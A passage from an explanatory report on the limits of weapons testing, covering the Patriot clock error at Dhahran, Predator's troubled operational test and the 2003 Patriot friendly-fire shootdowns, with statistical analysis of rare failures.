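A designed experiment is no better than any other plan at finding failures that are rare under every condition. Sixteen successful night flights are still consistent with a failure rate of 17 percent at night. The testers also have to think of the right factors and be able to vary them, and they can't vary jamming if the range forbids it. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) supports designed experiments as a way to get the most information from scarce resources and to combine data from separate tests.

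### Accelerated tests and simulation

Accelerated testing means running a system faster or harder than in normal use. Running it faster helps most with software that acts rarely. If a program handles one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing it to the one-in-a-billion standard takes only 16 days, by Butler and Finelli's figures. A flight-control program handles at least ten inputs a second, so it has almost no idle time to skip.

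Many mechanical parts can be tested in fewer trials by running them harder. If a heavy load makes a bracket ten times more likely to crack, 300 trials under that load provide about as much evidence as 3,000 ordinary ones. This works only if engineers know the factor of ten and the bracket fails in the same way under both loads. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually has no equivalent of load, because it fails on particular combinations of events. In their view, stress tests can help programmers find bugs but are a poor basis for estimating reliability.

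Testers can run millions of trials in simulation and concentrate on the dangerous ones. In *importance sampling*, they make rare situations common in the simulation, then adjust the failure count to compensate. If a violent crosswind occurs on one flight in 1,000, they might put it in half of the simulated flights and count each failure in it as one five-hundredth of a failure. This greatly reduces the number of runs needed, but the testers must know how often the crosswind occurs, and the simulated drone must respond to it as the real one would.

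DOT&E accepts the need for simulation because live tests of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible", but it wants testers to keep comparing the predictions with physical results. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. Their main doubt was now whether the simulated surroundings were accurate and whether the software that marked each run as a success or failure could be trusted. A simulation of the Fort Benning course without its pine trees would have shown strong radio signals in all of a million runs, and flying a few drones there would have exposed the mistake.

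## Failures that appear only with long use: the Patriot clock and the Predator

Some faults grow while a system is running, so the number of trials is a poor guide to whether testing would reveal them. Suppose a pump overheats after 30 hours of continuous use. A team that runs it for four hours a day and lets it cool overnight could log 1,460 hours in a year without seeing the fault, while running it nonstop for one weekend would expose it.

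Field demonstrations are like the four-hour day. Hand-picked crews run freshly serviced equipment for a week or two and go home before the first major overhaul. Faults that depend on long operation, wear, a bad winter or routine upkeep by an ordinary unit have little chance to appear.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the nearby air base, did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

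When Patriot's radar picked up an object that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The system then processed radar returns only from a limited area around that point, called the *range gate*. If it detected the object inside the gate, it confirmed the object as a Scud. If the gate was in the wrong place, the system lost the missile.

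The clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on. To get seconds, the computer had to multiply the count by one tenth. In binary, one tenth is a fraction that never ends (0.000110011001100...), just as one third never ends in decimal. The computer's registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation, had only 24 bits. If one bit holds the sign, 23 are left for the fraction, and the computer drops the rest. The remaining value is 209,715/2,097,152, or about 0.0999999046, so each tick was slightly short:

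0.1 − 0.0999999046 = 0.0000000954 seconds

Over 100 hours the clock counted 3,600,000 ticks:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO's table gives the same error, along with the distance by which it moved the range gate:

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
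| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a Scud moving at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because Patriot lost a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, which took about 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

A slow clock alone would not necessarily have caused this failure. Successive radar detections are close together in time, so if both times had contained the same error, subtracting one from the other would have removed almost all of it. Because the shift grew with the total running time, the software must have been comparing a time that had the error with one that didn't.

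The designers built Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and expected it to run for only a few hours at one site before moving to avoid detection. After four hours, the gate for such an aircraft would have been off by about nine metres. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles more than twice as fast.

Any test that copied the designers' assumptions would have missed the fault, however often the testers repeated it. But after about 20 hours of continuous operation, the fault would have affected every Scud engagement, so a single test with a target arriving on the second day could have found it.

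### Two weeks of warning

The Army received evidence of the problem from Israel two weeks before the attack. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders chose not to use portable ones because they feared the recorders might unexpectedly shut the system down. (The lack of recordings later made it harder to determine how many Scuds Patriot had stopped.) Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software. The data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of continuous running.

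The shift was proportional to running time, so a 20 percent shift after eight hours meant a 50 percent shift after 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials had not used the data to work out this limit. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours at a stretch. But they did confirm the loss of accuracy, and they released corrected software on 16 February.

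On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them a software change was coming. The message did not give a number of hours. Officials presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance.

Telling crews how often to restart the system might have saved the 28 soldiers. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so restarting every few hours would have kept the gate close to its target. The corrected software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, according to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), and Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

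The Army has since run an endurance test to check that running the Patriot for long periods does not cause other problems. Such a test is simple compared with shooting down a missile, but someone has to think of running the system for longer than its designers intended.

### Predator over Bosnia

Predator had more ordinary problems with ice, worn parts, poor manuals and confusing controls. The demonstration contract, which GAO dates to January 1994, ran for 30 months and covered three systems and ten aircraft. A standard Predator system later had four aircraft and a ground station. The Pentagon considered the technology mature because the design came from the Gnat 750, a drone developed for the Central Intelligence Agency.

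Commanders in Bosnia liked Predator because it sent live video, while satellites and U-2 spy planes often gave them pictures that were days old. US Atlantic Command, which represented the users, judged that Predator had enough military utility to justify buying more, and the aircraft became a formal acquisition program in August 1997.

Predator flew far more in Bosnia than it could have in a few days on a range. A program slide archived by the Federation of American Scientists lists 419 missions and 3,679 flight hours over three deployments, the last then still under way. That much flying revealed many faults. Even the test office's early assessment of the demonstration, as GAO summarised it, had found Predator deficient in mission reliability, documentation and pilot training.

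DOT&E's *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System*, part of the test office's annual report for fiscal year 1998, states that weather affected nearly half of the missions from March 1996 to December 1997. The de-icing system then in development would probably help with fewer than 10 percent, because operators would still avoid launching into persistent ice. The squadron also stood down for the winter and returned to Hungary, its base for Bosnia operations, in March 1998.

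System failures affected another 12 percent of the missions. By the end of 1997, Predator was flying about 36 hours on average between failures that affected a mission, against a requirement of 40. That may look like a near miss, but the missions in the requirement were much longer than the ones Predator had been flying. If failures arrive at a steady average rate, the chance of completing a mission of t hours is e^(−t/M), where M is the average time between failures:

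- For the average mission, 10.9 hours: e^(−10.9/36) ≈ 74 percent
- For the required mission, 25 hours: e^(−25/36) ≈ 50 percent

DOT&E's own figures match. Crews completed 74 percent of the missions that weather did not affect, but DOT&E predicted that they would complete less than 50 percent of 25-hour missions. Meeting the 40-hour requirement would have raised that prediction only to about 54 percent. According to a briefing published by NDIA, a defence industry association, a drone needs to average 108 hours between failures to have an 80 percent chance of completing a 24-hour mission, and 228 hours to have a 90 percent chance.

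Even the prediction for long missions may have been too optimistic. DOT&E warned that failure rates measured on short flights might be lower than those on long ones. The formula assumes that an engine is no more likely to fail in its twentieth hour of flight than in its second, and short flights can't test that assumption.

### The test in Nevada

The Air Force's test centre, AFOTEC, ran Predator's initial operational test in October 2000 at Indian Springs, Nevada. By then the Air Force had already bought all 12 systems it planned to own. DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) describes three phases. AFOTEC first collected reliability data from several months of training flights. It then flew two missions to try out tasks such as supporting air strikes and adjusting mortar fire. In the last phase, a unit of 58 people with four aircraft simulated a deployment and tried to watch an area continuously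 for seven days.

Poor weather grounded the aircraft three times during the test, and the range was unavailable for another 24 hours, so the unit flew only a little more than half the planned hours. The de-icing wings, meant to solve the problem found in Bosnia, were not flown because the program office had discovered an unsafe flight profile. Some conditions were also easy, because the operators regularly trained over the same ranges and so met few surprises. DOT&E still considered the test adequate to support its conclusions.

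The main measure was effective time on station, the share of the required period that an aircraft spends over its target. The Air Force wanted 75 percent at 400 nautical miles from base, excluding time lost to weather. To avoid gaps, a second Predator had to arrive before the first left, with a single ground station controlling both. DOT&E estimated from the test data that Predator could reach 60 percent that way. An earlier simulation had predicted about 80 percent, but it assumed unlimited spare parts and used the required reliability instead of the reliability Predator had shown. The changeover procedure was so exacting and confusing that the local commander banned it shortly after the test.

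Maintenance was another obstacle. Predator needed preventive maintenance every 19.4 hours on average, but continuous coverage called for flights of at least 20 hours, so maintenance would typically be due before the aircraft landed. Mechanics found their technical manuals inadequate. The test ended with 16 reports of mission-critical deficiencies, many of them about how people had to work with the system.

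Under operational conditions, the Predator's errors in locating targets were about twice what the requirement allowed. That might not matter to a user who only wants to know whether trucks are on a road, but it matters a great deal to someone who passes the coordinates to an artillery unit. The cameras also fell short at the required distance of 30,000 feet except in daylight, which pushed crews to fly lower, closer to enemy guns and often into bad weather.

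In its September 2001 report to Congress, DOT&E found Predator neither operationally effective nor suitable. AFOTEC had reviewed the same test and called it effective, with "limitations and difficulties", and suitable despite continuing reliability problems. The two offices agreed on what had gone wrong, but DOT&E gave more weight to the missions in the requirement that the shortcomings seriously affected, such as combat search and rescue and continuous coverage.

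### The losses

By March 2002 the Pentagon had acknowledged losing about 20 Predators since the program began, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* (2002). An Air Force official said most had gone down over enemy territory. At least three crashed in the first months of the war in Afghanistan, two of them because of icing. Predator could fly above most bad weather, but its pictures from that height were too poor, so crews flew it down into the clouds. The Nevada test had revealed both the weak cameras and the icing problem.

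The Congressional Research Service (2003) put the accident rate of drones at about 100 times that of crewed aircraft. But no pilot dies when a Predator crashes. In an October 2001 briefing archived by FAS, Pentagon officials described their drones as "attritable", meaning that the military could accept losing some, especially when the alternative was to risk a crewed aircraft. At about $2.5 million each, 20 Predators cost roughly as much as one Global Hawk, a larger reconnaissance drone. As the Air Force gained experience, the rate of serious mishaps fell to less than half its earlier level by 2006, although the number of mishaps was rising because Predators flew so much more.

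### Predator goes to war anyway

The Air Force and the CIA went ahead with arming Predator before it had passed testing. In tests in early 2001, Predators fired 16 Hellfire missiles at old tank hulks. Twelve hit directly, three landed just behind the tank, and one missed by miles. The Air Force called the work experimental, and DOT&E had received neither the test results nor a plan for buying the armed version.

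Armed Predators were in Uzbekistan three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the Mitchell Institute (2022), an aerospace policy institute. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (Duray, 2019) recounts that one fired a Hellfire missile on 7 October, the first night of the war in Afghanistan. Air Force officials were still drafting the armed version's requirements two years later, according to DOT&E.

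Predator's users were enthusiastic. Crews of AC-130 gunships, heavily armed aircraft that circle their targets, could receive its video directly and study a convoy before they arrived. An Air Force general who had read the test report told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "That's very interesting, because it's working well with us." Shephard Media's *US Air Force Predators achieve 500,000 Flight Hours* reports that the fleet eventually passed that mark, with 87 percent of the hours flown in combat. Predators became central to American operations, including some strikes that killed the wrong people.

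The demonstration's supporters could also point to Kosovo. DVIDS's account of the 1999 air war, *Predator Demonstrates Worth Over Kosovo*, argues that Predator would not have flown in the war if the Pentagon had followed its normal acquisition process. That is probably right, because Predator did not reach its initial operational test until the following year, and DOT&E judged that it failed.

### What each judgement measured

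The general was judging Predator by the video that reached him, so he had nothing to judge on a foggy morning when it stayed on the ground. DOT&E started from the coverage the Air Force had asked for and counted everything that was missing, including most of the hours lost to breakdowns and maintenance.

DOT&E explained the gap between the two verdicts in much the same way. Units in the field used Predator well within its known limits and had developed workarounds that were often cumbersome but somewhat effective. AccessWDUN, a local news site, reported that one workaround was to keep the aircraft grounded unless the weather was perfect. This is a reasonable way to use an imperfect aircraft, but it means that a good combat record is partly a result of flying only in good weather.

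The Air Force itself wrote the requirement that Predator provide 75 percent coverage at 400 nautical miles, in July 1997, after two years of flights over Bosnia. Some of Predator's defenders argued that the standards were extraordinarily high, but the Air Force could have asked for less if nobody needed that much. Its stated need may have been a poor guide to what commanders would find useful in Afghanistan, where even occasional live video was a large improvement on old photographs.

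The decision to send Predator to war in 2001 was defensible, and so was DOT&E's verdict. The verdict was a good reason not to plan an operation that depended on continuous coverage through an Afghan winter, but it would not have justified keeping Predator out of the war altogether.

Predator's users also had an advantage over Alpha Battery's crew because they knew many of their system's limits. A pilot can see fog and wait for it to clear. The crew at Dhahran had a workaround that took 90 seconds, but nobody had told them when to use it, and the drifting range gate gave them no obvious reason to ask. A fault that stays hidden until it matters is much more dangerous than one that users can see and avoid, which may be tolerable even if it is common. Additional favourable reports from users do little to rule out a hidden fault.

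### Why suitability gets less attention

Other drones of Predator's time had similar problems. Aviation Week's *Report calls Army Shadow TUAV 'not operationally suitable'* describes a similar verdict on the Shadow, a smaller Army drone, in the test office's report for fiscal year 2002. An early assessment of Global Hawk said it needed to be more reliable under heavy use and to have better-developed plans for training and supply. Troops had also found Hunter hard to keep running.

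One reason is that nobody collected the data needed to predict them. RAND's *Balancing Rapid Acquisition of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Support Considerations* explains that the Air Force developed many of its drones as prototypes to demonstrate new capabilities, without gathering the reliability and maintenance data that planners normally use to decide how much support a system needs. Without such data, planners can only guess how many spare engines to send, and if they send too few, they find out when aircraft start to sit idle.

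Money was another reason. In 2002 DOT&E complained that programs had to pay part of the test ranges' overhead as well as the cost of their own tests, which gave managers an incentive to test less during development. Only one of the armed services had given DOT&E figures on the effect. They indicated that more of its systems were failing to meet suitability requirements than under the previous funding arrangements.

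Suitability problems can often be fixed once someone has measured them. DOT&E's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2011) judged the Reaper, Predator's larger successor, suitable after its initial operational test. It also judged the aircraft effective in the "killer" role, attacking targets, but the test did not assess the "hunter" role.

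## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Army had long since corrected the clock that failed at Dhahran. The Pentagon had spent about $3 billion improving Patriot since 1991, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, and the newest version, PAC-3, had finished its operational test only six months earlier.

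Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, confirmed that the batteries destroyed eight and judged the ninth engagement a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Patriot would have earned a nearly perfect score in a test that counted only its performance against enemy missiles.

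### The Tornado

The Tornado, the second aircraft of a pair, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

A Patriot crew protecting ground troops was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the crew's screen identified it as an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, heading straight for them. The computer's criteria for these missiles were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a descending jet met them. The battery also sent an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules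 of engagement allowed, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The transponder had probably lost power. Ground crew had checked its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. Some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for flying without IFF. The Patriot battery also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board considered this a contributing factor, though a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode.

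The Patriot crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the air traffic would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Waiting might also have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified it as its path changed. The board put the crew's time to decide at about a minute. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, puts it at under ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), perhaps because he counts from a later moment. MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it. Even with a full minute, people who think a missile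 is heading for them have a strong reason not to wait.

US Central Command's investigation blamed the transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, which is more useful for preventing another shootdown. Over tens of thousands of flights, some transponders will fail, and a battery that is safe only when they all work will eventually fire at a friendly aircraft.

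### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a battery fired. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they left batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so the computer could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

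MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that two PAC-3 interceptors killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of an F/A-18. The missile they were launched to intercept did not exist. A PAC-3 turns on its own seeker as it approaches its target, and the seeker found White's aircraft, which happened to be nearby.

In Hawley's 2007 report, the system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. In his 2017 account, however, the false track appeared first and the computer never misjudged the aircraft itself. Testers could look for the first error by flying jets past a battery. To find the second, they would need enough radars close together to create a false track, and a friendly jet near the place where the interceptor starts searching.

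The physicist Theodore Postol suggested to MIT Technology Review that neighbouring batteries had picked up each other's radar signals. John Pike, a defence analyst, said the Army had never planned to have so many batteries working so close together. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, so outsiders can't confirm Postol's explanation. If he is right, no demonstration with a single battery could have revealed the fault.

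An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The standby procedure was also partly to blame, because under it an order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire. Commanders had introduced it as a safety measure less than two weeks earlier.

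The Air Force then forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission, so the ban effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody was hurt. Government Executive reports that the Patriot crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that its radar had wrongly identified the F-16 as hostile.

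### Five causes

The two fatal shootdowns had less in common than the official summaries suggest:

| Cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A descending jet fitted very broad rules | Interference created a track with no object behind it |
| IFF | The transponder did not answer, and the battery had no Mode 1 codes | No known role |
| Isolation | The crew had only a relayed radio link | The battalion was in contact and gave the order |
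| Automatic operation | The crew launched the missile | The system fired once a launcher was ready |
| Training and trust | The Army had taught crews to fire early and trust the system | The director apparently forgot, or did not know, what "ready" would do |

A working transponder would have saved the Tornado but probably not the F/A-18. Taking the batteries out of automatic mode would probably have saved the F/A-18, but according to the British account, a person decided to fire at the Tornado. Hawley traces both losses to the Army's choice of automatic operation after 1991. This explanation is convincing for the F/A-18, but automation contributed to the Tornado's loss mainly because the Patriot crew believed the symbol on their screen.

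Some causes lay outside the Patriot system. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for returning to its base, but the officers who wrote those procedures had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, which would reduce the risk even if the transponder or the software failed.

### Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties

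Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war. The two shootdowns amount to one per 20,500 sorties. At that rate, testers would need about 61,000 friendly sorties, about 1.5 times the war's total, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one shootdown, according to the zero-failure formula. A test with 500 friendly flights would have had about a 2 percent chance.

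Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one in 5,700 sorties to one in 170,000. Even at the highest rate in that range, 500 flights would have had only about an 8 percent chance of showing the problem.

The rate per observation was far lower. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot batteries had observed every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and two shootdowns would be a rate of less than one per million. No aircraft flew past every battery, but a battery could observe the same aircraft more than once. The Defense Science Board also said there could have been millions of observations.

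These calculations treat the sorties as a random sample, but testers do not have to sample at random. They could have switched off a jet's transponder and sent it down the normal return route towards an isolated battery. The Tornado met the computer's criteria by descending towards its base without answering IFF, so a few such passes would probably have produced the same false symbol. The F/A-18's case would have been harder to stage because it depended on interference and on a procedure that did not exist before the war.

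### Friends and enemies in the same sky

Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. The same two shootdowns give an error rate of one in 20,500 when divided by the number of friendly sorties instead of the number of times Patriot fired.

*Bayes' rule* connects the two. Suppose that a share e of the objects in the sky are enemy missiles. The classifier raises an alarm for an enemy missile with probability a, and for a friendly aircraft with probability b. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

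P(enemy | alarm) = ae / (ae + b(1 − e))

The table shows how a hypothetical classifier would perform in a hypothetical mass attack and with the numbers from Iraq. The classifier catches 99 percent of missiles and mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile.

| | Mass missile attack | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 900 | 9 |
| Friendly flights | 100 | 41,000 |
| Expected correct alarms | 891 | 8.9 |
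| Expected false alarms | 0.1 | 41 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 0.01% | 82% |

A crew that fired at every alarm would almost never be wrong in the mass attack, but in Iraq the same crew, with the same equipment, would be wrong about four times in five.

The real system did much better than this. It hit two friendly aircraft and engaged nine missiles. Crews may have rejected other false alarms, in which case the classifier's own error rate was higher than one in 20,500. With so few enemy missiles, Patriot would have had to fire at no more than one in about 450,000 friendly sorties to bring the friendly share of engagements below 1 percent.

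The ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles also affects how loose the rules should be. Suppose that looser rules raise the share of missiles caught from 98 to 99 percent, but double the false alarms from one in 2,000 friendly flights to one in 1,000. The change is clearly worthwhile in the mass attack, where on average it catches nine more missiles and adds one-twentieth of a false alarm. It is a bad choice in Iraq, where it catches only about one-tenth of a missile more and adds 20 false alarms.

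The problem was worse for anti-radiation missiles. All nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged were ballistic missiles, and the only target that an American battery shot down as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. If the enemy fires no missiles of a given kind, every alarm for that kind is false, however accurate the classifier is. The British board similarly said that the programmers should have based the rules on the known threat from Iraq.

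Unreliable IFF makes it harder to tell friendly aircraft from missiles. Friendly sorties outnumbered the missiles Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one. If 5 percent of friendly aircraft failed to answer an IFF signal and enemy missiles never answered, an object that didn't answer would still be more than 200 times as likely to be friendly as to be a missile. Patriot would also have to rely on the object's flight path, but a descending Tornado could satisfy the flight-path rules for identifying a missile.

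The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion from the ratio of friends to enemies. It judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training that went with it, suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for conditions in Iraq.

### A person at the console

One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against Soviet nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to operate at the edge of space during a nuclear attack, where there would be few friendly aircraft and no time for discussion. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, in much more crowded airspace.

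The Army knew this when it first fielded Patriot in 1984, and told units not to use automatic mode. But crews used automatic mode against Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and the mode's apparent success encouraged the Army to rely on it. Hawley heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but they were anecdotal and no aircraft was lost.

Automatic operation left crews to watch for the computer's mistakes. After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that people are bad at watching a system that is nearly always right, and that they lose practice in the skills they need when it is wrong. The Army had also reduced its crews' training and experience after 1991. In Hawley's view, an automatic system supervised by a poorly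 trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

Even an alert operator needs information beyond the computer's symbol to judge whether the symbol is right. The crew that shot down the Tornado had few ways to check it other than IFF, which the computer's classification already depended on. A data link showing where friendly aircraft were would have given them an independent check.

People can still shoot down a friendly aircraft when they have more information and make the decision themselves. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier over the Red Sea, after mistaking it for an enemy missile. Both airmen ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, faulted the captain's decision to fire. It also found that the crew had trained too little with the rest of the carrier's group and had not challenged the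 captain forcefully enough. Like the Patriot crews in 2003, the cruiser's crew was expecting missiles while many friendly aircraft were in the air.

The three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026 are not further evidence against Patriot, because a Kuwaiti fighter reportedly shot them down.

### What the Army knew before the war

The IFF problem was already known. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. According to an Army briefing from the summer of 2003, described by Government Executive, too few aircraft had been positively identified in earlier exercises and tests in the Middle East, partly because the volume of IFF signals overloaded the transponders.

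Philip Coyle, a former head of the test office, told Government Executive that joint tests since the early 1990s had shown communication problems in telling friend from foe. In 1995 Coyle had reported that the services' systems used different message formats, terms and methods for matching tracks, which made their data hard to combine. In 2003 the crew that fired at the Tornado had no data link.

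Specialists, at least, also knew the dangers of automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper applying existing research on people and automation to air defence, and urged the Army's developers to be careful with automatic mode, but he did not persuade them. When he showed the paper to the Army's investigators 12 years later, one of them said it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

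Hawley has a stake in how his own foresight is judged, and the paper was unpublished at the time. It also could not have been used to predict how often Patriot would shoot down a friendly aircraft. Hawley says specialists can predict the kinds of error people will make with a system much better than how many they will make or when. But the Army did not need a precise rate to teach crews that the computer could be wrong.

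According to Hawley's 2007 report, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully correct the fault in later software, and the Army did not account for it in crews' training or procedures. Everyone assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but no one tested whether they could.

Hawley also criticizes his own profession. The Army's human-factors specialists had assessed Patriot for about 20 years, mostly by examining its controls and displays and giving operators questionnaires. When earlier tests showed that people were struggling, the usual response was to call it a training problem and leave it for later, and most of these problems never received any attention. The specialists' formal assessments did not discuss whether people could supervise the system effectively, even though Hawley had raised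 the question in 1992.

### The PAC-3 test of 2002

*PAC-3 Production to Continue Despite Program Shortcomings* (Boese, 2002) reports that PAC-3 missed only one of ten targets in developmental testing. In four operational flight tests between February and May 2002, with soldiers operating the system, PAC-3 missiles destroyed two of their five assigned targets and hit a third without destroying it. Each test went wrong for a different reason. In one, a ground computer gave the missile an inaccurate cue, and in another, a launcher lost power while preparing to fire.

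Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran American missile defence, still recommended fielding PAC-3 as soon as possible. He called the faults "not severe" and argued that the Army had nothing equivalent. PAC-3's later performance against Iraqi missiles supports this judgement. The *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's fiscal year 2003 report notes that PAC-3 had failed to demonstrate *ripple fire*, the launch of two interceptors in quick succession at one target. Engineers corrected a related software problem, and PAC-3 successfully engaged two missiles in Iraq using ripple fire.

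The published results dealt mainly with enemy targets. DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2002* states that the operational test, together with earlier developmental and lethality testing, was adequate to assess PAC-3 against "a set of existing and postulated threats". The detailed findings are in a classified report from October 2002. The public summary does not mention the risk to friendly aircraft, though the classified report may have covered it. The director's introduction a year later does not mention the shootdowns.

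Before 2002, the test office had already reported that the PAC-3 ground system had difficulty identifying, classifying and tracking targets, and that these problems had to be fixed before fielding, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Report Highlights Hurdles for Missile Defenses*. PAC-3 had by then hit six targets in six attempts, but the testers had chosen those targets, so the hits gave little information about how the radar and computer would handle other objects in the sky.

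A separate operational test of Patriot's communications in June 2002 left open whether software fixes to a new data link would hold under heavy traffic. During an earlier large exercise, the link to the battalion command post had developed faults that could stop the exchange of data. The program manager demonstrated the fixes in the June test, but that test was less demanding than the exercise, so DOT&E recommended trying the link again in a large exercise. The Army had no plans at the time to install the link at that command post.

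### A failure to act

The shootdowns happened mainly because the Army did not act on evidence it had before the war. Exercises and tests had shown that IFF was unreliable and that the computer could misclassify what it detected. Research on automation had shown that people were poor supervisors of automatic systems.

Nobody seems to have known beforehand that the Tornado's transponder could lose power without warning its crew, or that interference could send an interceptor towards a passing jet. Better testing might have found the transponder fault fairly cheaply. But a Patriot crew that expected some aircraft on its own side not to answer identification signals, and some alarms to be false, would have been less likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft, even without knowing the causes.

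One could defend the Army's priorities, because it feared that Iraq would fire missiles with chemical warheads, and a crew that hesitated might have let one through. But several of the remedies would hardly have weakened missile defence. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted two that would not have slowed an engagement with a ballistic missile: a radio check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

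The Army's handling of test results made it easier to fix equipment than training. If an operational test revealed an equipment fault, the program manager had to produce a plan to correct it before the equipment could go to units, and an independent evaluator checked progress. According to Hawley's 2007 report, the evaluator could tell the training command if a test showed that crews were badly trained, but could not demand a plan. Because Patriot's remaining risk depended so heavily on what the crew did, the most important findings were ones that no one was obliged to respond to.

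After 2003, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added more oversight of decisions to fire, and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. Around 2006, it tested software meant to correct the faults seen in Iraq, but simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley reports heavy pressure to approve the software anyway and fix the problems later. He wrote that by 2017, these simulated shootdowns still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

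## Failures that appear only against an opponent who adapts

Patriot shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 under conditions that arose by accident. An enemy who studies a weapon can look for such conditions and create them on purpose.

Suppose a drone's radio link works against 23 of 24 jammer settings and fails against the other. Testers who pick settings at random will see a failure in about 4 percent of runs. An enemy crew that finds that setting will use it every time, and nearly every drone that flies past will lose its link. The zero-failure formula doesn't account for this, because it is valid only if the failure rate stays the same after the test.

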